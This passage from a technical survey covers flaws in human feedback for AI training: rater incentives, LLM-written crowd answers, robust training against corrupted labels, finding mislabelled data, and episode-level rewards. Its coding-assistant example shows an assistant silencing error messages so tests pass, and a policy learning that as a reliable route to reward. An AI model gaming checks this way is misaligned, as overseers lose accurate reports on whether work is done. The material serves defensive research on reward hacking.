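Always saying "good" earns nothing, whatever the other rater does. Judging by length earns more than twice as much as honest work and takes less effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that any scheme has this problem in some settings if it uses only the raters' reports and does not rely on knowing how careful answers are distributed. In those settings, raters who coordinate on an irrelevant cue that is easy to judge do better than honest ones.

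The score has another weakness on rating scales. A rater who would give an essay 1 out of 5 expects others to give it 1 or 2, so raters can agree more often by reporting every 2 as a 1. In 325,523 peer assessments from a large provider of online courses, the condition that rules this out held for about a third of questions with three options and for none with more. Shnayder and colleagues therefore propose a version that also counts answers as agreeing if they tend to occur together. If raters have no shared cue of the kind just described, no other behaviour earns more than honesty under this version, and answering without looking at the work earns less.

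Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme in which developers compare a random share of answers with a trusted evaluation and pay a flat rate for the rest. If careful work costs a rater c per item and raises the expected bonus on a checked item by b, a rater gains by working carefully and reporting honestly when the share of checked items exceeds c/b. If c is 6 cents and b is 60 cents, that share must exceed 10%. The scheme needs no more trusted evaluations than one that combines them with any of the peer prediction methods Gao and colleagues examined. It also makes honesty the best choice for each rater regardless of what the others do.

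None of these payments is designed for people who want to steer the model. A 60-cent bonus will not change the answers of someone who could gain thousands of recommendations for their product. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly assume that raters care only about their pay, which excludes, for example, a reviewer who wants to bring customers to a particular restaurant.

### Automated answers

Paid raters can now use language models as a shared cue, which works much better than length. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for online studies, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. A 2023 estimate put the share of crowd workers who relied on them for writing tasks at 30% to 40%. Blocking copy and paste, showing the prompt as an image and giving explicit instructions reduce this use but don't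 eliminate it. These figures are for written answers, and the share could be lower for comparisons that take a single click.

A minority of raters who make the same mistakes can make the majority wrong much more often. In the opening example, 25 independent raters with an error rate of 20% produced a wrong majority on only 0.04% of ordinary prompts. If eight of the 25 copy the same wrong answer from a language model, the majority is wrong whenever at least five of the other 17 raters err, which happens 24% of the time.

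*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to this problem. The developers get answers from a language model and measure how far raters agree beyond what those answers explain. The method reportedly detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing data. For raters who judge by length, the equivalent would be to score long and short responses separately. Within each group, these raters would always agree, both on the same task and on different ones, so they would earn 0. The correction works only for a cue that the developers have thought of and can reproduce.

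Developers have less control over ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible with anonymous users. It proposes using known differences in quality between models to filter and weight users' answers. This can identify careless users, but someone who wants to promote a product can compare the models accurately and lie only about the product.

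The evidence on automated answers concerns people saving effort. The works on strategic feedback discussed here offer proofs and constructed examples about raters who try to steer a model, but they do not measure how often raters try this.

### Treating false answers as rare outliers

Robust methods try to limit the damage without finding out who misreported or why. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction δᵢ to the Bradley-Terry formula for each comparison i:

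P(observed choice) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δᵢ)))

Training fits the rewards and the corrections together, with a penalty λ·|δᵢ| that keeps most corrections at exactly zero. When the reward model gives the observed choice a probability below 1 − λ, the correction becomes positive and raises that probability to 1 − λ, which limits how much that choice can affect the fitted rewards.

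In simulated robot control, the method beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings. On real data, it flagged 1.2% of chatbot dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of summary comparisons as corrupted. Choices by the language model Claude 3 matched the labels on flagged comparisons less often than the labels on the rest.

The method assumes that corrupted answers are sparse. If s of n answers are corrupted, the bound on the squared error of the rewards contains a term proportional to s/n. If s grows only with the square root of n, s/n falls from 1% at 10,000 answers to 0.1% at a million. If organised raters corrupt a steady 5% of the answers, s/n stays at 5%, as expected of a systematic error.

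Organised raters can also become the majority on one topic by concentrating their votes there. If they cast 80% of the votes on a prompt, all for the worse response, ordinary training fits a gap of 1.39 in that response's favour. With λ = 0.5, the robust method treats the honest 20% as outliers and widens the gap to 1.95. Like decoupled feedback, the robust method needs a sound majority where the errors occur, not just in the data set as a whole.

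It also matters which comparisons are mislabeled. In one of the robot tests, Bukharin and colleagues reversed the labels of the quarter of pairs in which the better option was most obvious. Ordinary training then achieved 8% to 21% of the return from training on the true reward, and the robust method achieved 16% to 26%.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, design a defence against attackers who choose which labels to reverse. For a simple class of policies, developers can calculate before training how much each reversal would change the training signal. They then remove or down-weight the K comparisons with the largest possible effect. Reversing a label does not change the size of this effect, so an attacker cannot use it to hide a comparison. But developers have to know an upper limit on the number of reversed labels.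 The comparisons they remove are also often informative, so the defence introduces error when nobody is attacking.

### Honest raters, chosen for their views

The person who assigns the work can also distort the feedback, even if every rater is honest. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated a collector who uses past answers to predict which raters will judge each item harshly, and assigns items based on those predictions. The collector kept each rater's workload, the number of raters per item and, for the chatbot data, the demographic mix the same.

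In one test, 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot responses. A model trained on ordinary assignments flagged 16% of new responses as unsafe, and one trained on the collector's assignments flagged 72%. In three other tests on chatbot data, the effect was only 5 to 9 percentage points, and in one of these it could have been due to chance. With ratings of hazards in traffic videos, the collector could shift the model's scores by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction. Setting some of the assignments by a public rule that ignores past answers reduced the collector's influence on the video scores.

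Counting participants would not reveal any problem with these data. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend checking which participants judged which items. The simplest precaution is to assign items at random and keep a record of the assignments.

### Listing interests, capping influence and comparing periods

**List who gains from which behaviour.** For a coding assistant, the list might begin like this:

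| Who | What they gain from | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | Answering quickly | Short response times, and choices that follow length or a language model's answer |
| Maker of a software library | Frequent recommendations of that library | A preference for the library even when the code is worse |
| User with a forbidden request | Fewer refusals | Thumbs-down ratings for every refusal, including clear-cut ones |
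| Supplier of the ratings | Scores that please the client | Lenient raters on the items that the client cares about |

Payments and checks on effort address the first row. The other rows call for limits on influence.

A cap on comparisons per person limits how much one rater can change the reward model. Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons between responses that use a certain library and responses that do not. One rater supplies 200 of them and always chooses the library, while the others split evenly. The library wins 600 to 400, and the reward model learns a difference of 0.41 in its favour. With a cap of 20 comparisons per person, the library wins 420 to 400, and the difference shrinks to 0.05. The cap should apply to each topic separately, because 200 answers can shift the result on one topic while being a tiny share of a large data set. It also requires some proof that accounts belong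 to different people, since one person with ten accounts could still supply all 200 comparisons. Developers can test for remaining influence by refitting the reward model without each of the most active raters in turn and checking whether any important ranking changes.

Comparing a rater's reports over time can show whether they changed when the rater gained a new incentive, for example by taking a new job or learning the published rule for combining answers. If a rater chose the library in 50 of 100 comparisons before that date and in 75 of 100 afterwards, a shift that large would occur by chance in only about one rater in 4,000. The library may have improved, so the comparison should include other raters over the same period. The equivalent sign for a group is that its members agree with each other far more on one topic than on the rest.

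Developers can also create the difference themselves by telling a random half of new raters that their answers will train the model and the other half that their answers are for research only, then using the answers as promised. About 390 raters per group, with one answer each, are enough to detect a shift from 50% to 60% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. A difference between the groups' answers suggests that knowing about the training changes what raters report, though some may just be taking more care. It does not show which raters changed their answers.

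A rater who fakes a preference from the first day leaves the same rating history as one who really holds it. When a rater has a lot to gain and the answer can be tested, such as which library runs faster, developers should measure it instead of asking.

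## Finding wrong labels from the history of training

Honest and consistent raters still produce some wrong labels, and nobody can recheck a million of them. The training history can help developers choose which ones to recheck. In the first epochs (passes through the training data), a network trained on all the examples tends to predict a different label for a mislabeled example. The history records these predictions, even if the network later learns to reproduce the wrong label.

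### Why networks learn common patterns before exceptions

Suppose 100 photos show the typical features of a cat, but only 80 have the label "cat" and the other 20 have the label "dog". In standard training, each photo pushes the network towards its own label. The strength of the push is 1 minus the probability that the network already gives to that label. If the network starts at 50% for each label, the total push through the shared features is

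80 · 0.5 − 20 · 0.5 = 30 in favour of "cat"

so the network begins to predict "cat" for all 100 photos. Once it gives "cat" a probability of 80%, the pushes balance, because 80 · 0.2 − 20 · 0.8 = 0. After that, the network can reduce its errors only by using details of single photos, such as a lamp in the background. Here each mislabelled photo pushes four times as hard as a correctly labelled one (0.8 against 0.2), so the network starts to memorize the wrong labels.

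*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) showed that even a linear model, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, learns in this order. In experiments with small networks, *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks* (2021) found that the error on mislabelled examples rose slightly at first, while the networks were learning the correctly labelled ones.

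Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured the two phases on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They replaced some of the 60,000 training labels with a random wrong digit and trained a small network for 200 epochs, with ten runs for each error rate:

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled digits still predicted correctly at epoch 5 | AUC of the loss, first 10 epochs | AUC of the loss, first 50 epochs |
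|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 95.7% | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 60% | 93.8% | 0.997 | 0.934 |
| 80% | 82.8% | 0.977 | 0.722 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label, so a low probability means a high loss. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher average loss than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

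The network began memorizing wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12, and memorization was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. By epoch 200 the network reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. When 40% of the labels were wrong, its accuracy on new digits peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5 and fell to 65.9% by the end. Averaging the loss over 50 epochs works less well than averaging over 10 because it includes many epochs in which the network has already memorized wrong labels.

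### Types of label error

Researchers usually test detection methods on errors they have inserted themselves, because they then know which labels are wrong. They call all of these errors "label noise", although some kinds are systematic. The kind of error determines how often the true class still appears among the labels:

| Type of error | How labels go wrong | The true class is the most frequent label as long as |
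|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every wrong class is equally likely | Fewer than 90% of labels are wrong (with ten classes) |
| Class-dependent | One class tends to get the label of another | Fewer than 50% of that class's labels are wrong |
| Feature-dependent | Examples with a certain feature tend to get the same wrong label | Fewer than 50% of the labels on those examples are wrong |

Uniform errors are the easiest to find because they are split evenly among the wrong classes. If 80% of the labels on images of a 3 are wrong, 20% are still 3, while each of the nine other digits gets only 8.9%. With K classes, the true class remains the most common label until the share of wrong labels reaches (K − 1)/K. When raters compare two responses, only one wrong label is possible, so the limit is 50%.

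A network can learn class-dependent errors from the start of training. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested changing 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit, so that a mislabelled 3 was always labelled 4. After one epoch, the network predicted the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images, compared with under 1% for uniform errors at the same rate. It also predicted the next digit for about 19% of all images of each digit, whether mislabelled or not, so it was learning the wrong rule rather than memorizing single images.

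The most extreme test replaced every label with a random wrong one. Images of each digit could then have any label except the correct one, and the network learned not to predict the correct digit. Its accuracy on new digits was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

Feature-dependent errors are common when some cases are harder to judge than others. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) gives the example that people may mislabel radar echoes from small vessels as buoys but rarely make this mistake with large vessels.

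### Turning a history into a flag

The simplest method averages each example's loss over the early epochs and flags the examples with the highest averages. Other methods track the margin, which is the network's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other class, or count how often the prediction changes. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) uses features of each example's sequence of losses to sort the examples into two clusters, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones.

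A network can also struggle with an example whose label is correct. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, studied the entropy of a network's predictions, which measures how undecided the network is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, summed over all classes k

Entropy usually falls during training for correctly labelled images and stays high for mislabelled ones. But one image of a harmless mole with the wrong label "melanoma" had nearly the same entropy curve as another mole that was correctly labelled but hard to recognize. Their method therefore also uses whether the prediction matches the label:

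1. Before training, choose one in every K + 1 examples at random and relabel them with a made-up class, such as "other lesions". With 10,015 skin images in seven classes, this is about 1,250 images.
2. Train the network. After each epoch, compute the entropy of its prediction for every example.
3. Give the entropy a plus sign if the most probable class is the label, and a minus sign if it is not.
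4. Add up the signed values over all epochs.
5. Flag every example whose total is below the average total of the deliberately mislabelled examples.

A small example with two classes and five epochs shows what the sign adds:

| Example | Probability of the label in epochs 1 to 5 | Sum without signs | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Hard, correct label | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 3.30 | 0.61 |
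| Wrong label | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 3.30 | −3.30 |

The second and third examples have identical entropy in every epoch. The network eventually predicts the given label for one but keeps predicting a different label for the other, and only the signed sum reflects this difference.

Li, Zheng and colleagues tested the method on skin images with inserted errors that followed the confusions of an ordinary classifier. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of wrong labels found. The second column, added for comparison, is the score for flagging every image:

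| Wrong labels | Flag everything | Entropy without signs | Signed entropy, last epoch only | Signed entropy, all epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 35% | 36% | 48% |
| 30% | 46% | 50% | 52% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 64% | 63% | 80% |

Both the sign and the history improve the result. At an error rate of 50%, the two simpler versions do worse than flagging everything. The full method's rise from 48% to 80% overstates its improvement, since a higher error rate makes a good F1 score easier to get.

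Li, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is partly heuristic. If the totals of real mislabelled examples were spread symmetrically around the average total of the planted ones, about half would lie above the threshold and go undetected.

On chest X-rays with real labeling errors, the method reached an F1 score of 83.6%, compared with 80.3% for the next best method, which averages the margin over training. The correct answers in this test came from a majority vote of five radiologists, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. The method also assumes that every example has exactly one right label, which is false for comparisons where raters have different but equally valid preferences.

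### Hard examples among the flags

When wrong labels are rare, even a fairly accurate detector flags mostly correct ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. It then flags 400 wrong labels and 950 correct ones, so about 70% of its flags are false alarms.

These false alarms are often unusual examples. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used a method based on predicted probabilities to look for errors in well-known test sets, and people then checked the flagged items. The correctly labelled images it had flagged included a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a runway seen from inside an aeroplane. Deleting every flagged example would remove many such images from the training data, which is another way to create a selection error.

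Changing a network's training task can make hard examples easier to distinguish from wrong labels. Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation*, look for misplaced joint markers in videos of premature infants. Their earlier method tracked how well a network learned to locate each joint, and it often flagged correct markers on hidden or blurred joints as errors. In the new method, the network receives the marked position and has to name the joint there. A misplaced marker then conflicts with the image at that point. Clustering the loss histories from this task found inserted errors with an F1 score of up to 91.9%.

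Another approach is to make the network slower to memorize. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) notes that networks trained with standard loss functions tend to fit wrong labels, which makes those labels harder to detect. It proposes loss functions that reduce the problem.

### Finding wrong labels after memorization

Sometimes nobody has kept the history, and only the trained model and its data are left. By then the model may have memorized its wrong labels, so its loss on them is low. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, use each example's gradient instead, which gives the direction and size of the change to the model's weights that the example calls for. If p is the probability of the label, the gradient has the form

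gradient = −(1 − p) · (pattern of changes)

When p rises from 0.6 to 0.999, the factor 1 − p shrinks from 0.4 to 0.001, so the gradient almost disappears. Dividing the gradient by its total size cancels this factor and leaves only the pattern, which the method compares with the average pattern of each class. A cat labeled "dog" has a pattern that fits neither class well, but changing the label to "cat" produces a pattern that fits the cats. The method flags an example if, after its label is changed to the nearest other class, its new pattern fits that class better than its original pattern fit the given class.

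The main test used CIFAR-10N, a set of small photos that people sorted into ten classes. In its noisiest version about 40% of the labels are wrong. After 40 epochs the models reproduced at least 99% of these wrong labels. The gradient patterns still separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss and two measures of gradient size. The results for one of the models show how much depends on timing:

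| Measure | After epoch 2 | After epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the loss | 0.980 | 0.757 |
| AUC of the label swap | 0.992 | 0.965 |
| Predictions that differ from the label (true error rate 39.4%) | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Labels flagged by the label swap (true error rate 39.4%) | 38.8% | 28.9% |

The ordinary loss from epoch 2 separates wrong labels from correct ones better than the gradient patterns do at the end of training. Developers who can still save an early version of the model therefore have little need for the more complicated gradient method. Anyone who compares only the final model's predictions with the training labels would conclude that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

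The label swap found 72% of this model's wrong labels, and 97% of the labels it flagged were in fact wrong. The labels it misses are mostly ones that people also confuse. In a test with 1,000 species, it recovered 97% of labels that had been changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one. It also worked less well on text, with an average AUC of 0.72 over nine tests, though the other measures that used only the final model averaged 0.53 to 0.58. Labels for language models may therefore be harder to check this way than labels for photos.

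### Wrong labels and wrong order in videos

A video can have wrong labels on some frames, or it can show steps in the wrong order even when every label is right. Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, tested both kinds of error on recordings of gallbladder operations, in which each frame is labeled with the current phase. They trained a network on one set of operations and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the network) after every epoch. They then ran all the checkpoints on other operations and averaged each frame's loss across the checkpoints. The network never trained on these operations, so it could not memorize their labels.

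In ten videos they gave some stretches of frames the wrong phase label, and the average loss identified the affected frames with an AUC of 0.92. In ten others they swapped two neighbouring phases, moving the frames together with their labels, and the AUC was 0.785. Networks that processed one frame at a time detected wrong labels well but were close to chance on the swapped phases, as expected, since each frame still matched its label. Detecting the swaps required a network that processes the sequence.

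Alwis and colleagues point out that a correct annotation can also have a high loss, because the operation took an unusual course or the phase is rare. They recommend using the score to decide what people should review first.

### When the wrong rule is the pattern

All of these methods flag labels that contradict a pattern, so they fail when the wrong labels form the pattern. Suppose labellers mark 10,000 edits by a coding assistant as "works" or "broken", based on whether the tests pass. In 500 of them, the assistant has silenced an error message without fixing the fault. These edits are all broken, but they pass the tests, so the labellers mark them all as "works". The labellers also mislabel 10% of the other 9,500 edits at random.

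Assume that the network can recognize the different kinds of edit. Before it memorizes anything, it gives each label about the probability with which that label appears on similar edits:

| Edits | Number | Typical loss early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit, right label | 8,550 | −ln 0.9 = 0.11 |
| Ordinary edit, wrong label | 950 | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 |
| Silenced error, wrong label | 500 | Close to 0 |

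Flagging every loss above 1 finds all 950 random mistakes with no false alarms, but it misses all 500 systematic ones, which have the lowest loss in the data set. Removing the flagged labels leaves 9,050, of which 5.5% are wrong, and the network's predictions match all of these wrong labels. A policy trained to get the label "works" would learn that silencing an error is the most reliable way to do so.

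Cleaning can even make the data worse. Suppose one labeller reads the code and correctly marks 25 of the 500 edits as "broken". The network gives all 500 edits a 95% probability of "works", so the 25 correct labels have a loss of −ln 0.05 = 3.00, the highest of all, while the 475 wrong ones have a loss of 0.05. The detector therefore flags the only correct labels in the group. Similarly, a robust training method treats honest raters as outliers when organised raters outnumber them.

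How early the network learns the wrong rule depends on how many edits share the feature and how easy the feature is to recognize. If the feature is rare, the loss may start high and then fall for all 500 edits at about the same time. A rare but correct rule would produce the same pattern, so a late drop in the loss does not show whether the labels are wrong.

A better summary of the training history would not help find these wrong labels, because the history depends only on the network's starting point, the examples, their labels and random choices such as the order of the data. As with the inverted rewards discussed earlier, if silencing the error really were the right fix, the labels would be the same, and so would the losses, margins and gradients.

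Systematic errors can be detected as long as they are in the minority. Li, Fan and colleagues moved 40% of the labels of certain classes to a similar class, and the label swap still reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99. The other 60% of those labels were right, so each class's average pattern still mostly reflected its true members. If most of the labels on examples with some feature are wrong, that average is no longer reliable for comparison.

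### What would expose a consistent error

The missing information has to come from outside the labels. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about measurements collected from scientific papers, where every paper that uses a certain unit may be misread in the same way. Once most values share such an error, no purely statistical method can distinguish it from the truth. That leaves physical knowledge, which can rule out impossible values, and provenance, the record of where each value came from.

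For the coding assistant, developers could use several kinds of outside information:

- **A test with a different weakness.** Instead of checking only that no error appears, a new test could trigger the original fault and check whether the program still produces the right result.
- **The source of each label.** If labellers who only ran the tests marked all the silenced errors as "works" and those who read the code marked nearly all of them as "broken", at least one group is systematically wrong.
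- **An expert check.** Checking any one of the 500 edits would reveal a wrong label, but the training history gives no reason to choose one of them.
- **A model trained on other data.** A pretrained network may contradict the wrong rule before it has learned from the new labels. Its objection is useful only if its earlier training data did not contain the same mistake.

Training data can pass example-by-example screening and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026). *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that data with little or no effect on its own can change a model's behaviour when combined with other data.

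### Testing a detector with planted errors

Developers need to record the probability that the network gives to each label after every epoch. They should start recording before the first epoch ends, because a pretrained network may learn the main patterns within one or two epochs. Developers often train reward models for only one epoch, so there may be no later epochs to compare. In that case, they can record the loss on each comparison just before the model first trains on it, when it cannot yet have memorized that label.

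Developers can test a detector by planting errors. If they reverse 200 labels at random and count how many the detector flags, they can estimate its detection rate with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. This test alone can be badly misleading. In the example with silenced errors, the detector would find all the randomly planted mistakes but miss 500 of the 1,450 real wrong labels. In a second test, developers can choose a recognizable feature, such as edits to configuration files, and reverse every label on the examples that have it. Repeating this test with 30%, 50% and 70% of those labels reversed shows at what point the detector starts to accept the wrong rule.

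Grouping the flags by labeller, date and instruction version also helps. If the detector flags 12% of one labeller's work and 3% of everyone else's, that labeller may have misunderstood the task or received harder cases. Giving some of the same items to other labellers would help distinguish these explanations. A low flag rate is weaker evidence, since labellers who all follow the same wrong rule may produce hardly any flags.

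## Comparing whole episodes instead of single steps

An AI agent can take a series of steps that each look acceptable and still do serious damage, because the harm can depend on how the steps combine. Checking one step at a time cannot reveal this kind of error, even if each reward or label is accurate.

### Two agents with the same steps

Suppose two agents clean up a server that holds a file and its backup. Agent A deletes the backup in half of its episodes and the original in the other half. Agent B deletes both in half of its episodes and neither in the rest.

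| Share of episodes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the backup | 50% | 50% |
| Deletes the original | 50% | 50% |
| Deletes both, so the data are lost | 0% | 50% |

Let x be the reward for deleting the backup and y the reward for deleting the original. Agent A deletes only the backup in half its episodes and only the original in the other half, so it averages ½x + ½y. Agent B deletes both in half its episodes and neither in the rest, so it averages ½(x + y) + ½ · 0, which is the same. Only B loses data, but no choice of x and y gives it a lower average than A. Adding up the bonuses in an episode exposes loops in a shaped reward, but it doesn't distinguish these agents on average.

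A reviewer who looks at single deletions has the same problem. Half of each agent's deletions remove backups and half remove originals, so even a million of them would not show which agent is dangerous. Comparing whole episodes shows it quickly, because five episodes from agent B have a 97% chance of including one in which both copies are gone, and agent A never produces such an episode.

The argument holds only if the reward for a deletion cannot depend on whether the other copy still exists. If developers add that fact to the state, they can penalize deleting the last copy, and only agent B will receive the penalty. This is often the easiest solution, but developers must know in advance which facts about the past matter.

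### Learning rewards that depend on history

When developers don't know which facts matter, a model can try to learn them from judgements of whole trajectories. Methods that learn rewards this way usually assume that people judge each step independently and add up the results. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, dropped this assumption. They let the reward for a step also depend on a hidden state h, which is a memory that changes as the episode goes on:

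return = R(s₀, a₀, h₁) + R(s₁, a₁, h₂) + …, where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The function δ updates the memory h after each step. In the example of the two agents, h would record which copies still exist. The learner receives the steps of each trajectory and a single label, the return, and has to infer both R and δ. Early and colleagues used a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next.

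They tested it on five simulated tasks. In one, an agent has to collect a key before a treasure zone gives any reward, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. In another, the treasure costs a point per step for the first 50 steps and earns a point per step afterwards. These are the average squared errors in the key task:

| Model | Error in returns | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
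| No memory, adds up step rewards | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts only the return | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, adds up step rewards | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The two models with memory predict returns about equally well. But when Early and colleagues calculated step rewards from the model that predicts only the return, the errors were about ten times as large as the other model's. Developers who test a learned reward only on returns can therefore miss that it credits the wrong steps.

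The policy also needs the memory. Agents trained on the true reward without the hidden state did poorly because they could not tell, for example, whether they already had the key. Agents given both the learned rewards and the learned memory performed nearly as well as those given the true rewards and hidden states, and did better on two tasks.

A program supplied all the labels in these experiments. Early and colleagues also tested the models with some labels swapped at random. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the best memory model performed as badly as the model without memory did on clean labels. Systematic errors by people could be harder to handle than this random noise. For example, if evaluators forget mistakes made early in a long episode, a model with memory can learn that early mistakes do not matter.

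### What one label says about the steps

A trajectory may list all 300 steps of an episode, but its label is a single number that does not show which steps were good or bad.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that knows every state and action in an episode but receives only the sum of the rewards. One sum is not enough to recover the step rewards, but several episodes with different combinations of steps can be. Suppose a coding assistant has three kinds of step:

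| Steps in the episode | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Edit, test | 3 |
| Edit, delete | −4 |
| Test, delete | −5 |

The second episode alone does not show whether the edit or the deletion was bad. All three episodes together give rewards of 2 for the edit, 1 for the test and −6 for the deletion. If the assistant always deleted a file after editing one, we could work out only the sum of the rewards for the edit and the deletion.

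When the totals are noisy, Efroni and colleagues use least squares, which finds the step rewards whose sums come closest to the observed totals. They prove that an agent can learn this way while it acts. The bound on its average regret per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples.

Least squares gives misleading answers when the true rewards do not add up over steps. Suppose an episode is worth −10 if the data are lost and 0 otherwise, and developers fit step rewards to equal numbers of episodes from agents A and B. The best fit is −3.33 for each deletion. The fit gives both agents an average return of −3.33, although the true averages are 0 for A and −5 for B. The records are complete and the labels are correct, so the error comes entirely from assuming that rewards add up.

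Even when rewards do add up, a single label per episode makes learning more expensive. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out the cost for learning from a fixed set of trajectories. If an episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, then getting within ε of the best return can take on the order of

H⁴ / ε² trajectories

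When the data cover the best policy's behaviour well, this many trajectories are also enough, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the length of the episodes then multiplies the number of trajectories by 16 for the same ε, or by 4 if ε is a fixed share of the highest possible return. Ren and Xie attribute an additional factor of H to having one total instead of H step rewards. The dependence on H is the same when people compare two trajectories instead of scoring them. An earlier paper, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), concludes that with good coverage there is no inherent statistical gap between feedback on whole episodes and feedback on single steps. Ren and Xie show that the remaining difference matters for long episodes.

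The amount of data needed can become prohibitive when an episode counts as a success only if every step is right. Ren and Xie prove that learning may take on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, where H is the number of steps. Suppose each of 20 steps has one right and one wrong option, and the choices in the data are random. Only about one trajectory in a million succeeds, and a failure shows only that at least one choice was wrong. If every step had a label, a single trajectory would reveal all 20 right choices.

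*The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes a compromise in which only every k-th step gets a label. With k = 30, a 300-step episode needs about ten step labels instead of 300. Between those labels, differences in outcomes are the only evidence of whether a step was correct.

### Small differences at every step

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a harmful departure from its task at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in an episode of 300 steps is

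1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If 1% of steps contain a departure, a reviewer who checks 60 randomly chosen steps would find one only 45% of the time. The rate per step also doesn't determine how many episodes are affected. If the departures cluster, the same 1% could come from one episode in 100 in which every step is harmful.

Small changes in a policy can add up in the same way. The usual penalty in RLHF compares the trained policy's action probabilities with those of the original model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulation in which a policy doses insulin for patients with diabetes, and its reward includes the cost of the insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin at each step, so its action probabilities stay close to the original ones and the penalty stays small. Over time, however, the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy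 range.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. They call this the occupancy measure, μ(s, a). It gives later steps less weight, as discounting does, and its values add up to 1. The average reward of a policy is then

J = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all states and actions

Their proof that penalties on action probabilities can fail uses an environment with a safe state and a harmful one that the agent can never leave. The developers' reward is right in other states but has the wrong sign in these two. The trained policy doubles the chance of moving from the safe state to the harmful one. The table works this out for two discount factors, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the penalty:

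| Discount factor | Chance of moving to the harmful state | Penalty per step in the safe state | Harmful state's share of the time in these two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.0039 | 50% → 67% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.0004 | 50% → 67% |

With a longer horizon, the penalty shrinks to a tenth of its size but the harm stays the same. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is an environment in which a policy scores better on the penalized objective while its true reward falls.

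A penalty on the occupancy measure does come with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the developers' reward and the true reward under the original policy. Measure gains in standard deviations of each reward, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, which grows quickly when the new policy visits states that the original one rarely did. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in developers' reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

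With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the square root is 0.3, so a gain of 0.4 in the developers' reward guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. A gain below 0.3 does not guarantee any improvement. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the original policy sometimes visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations that researchers later used to test reward repair, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) with chi-squared penalties, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

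| Simulation | Original policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
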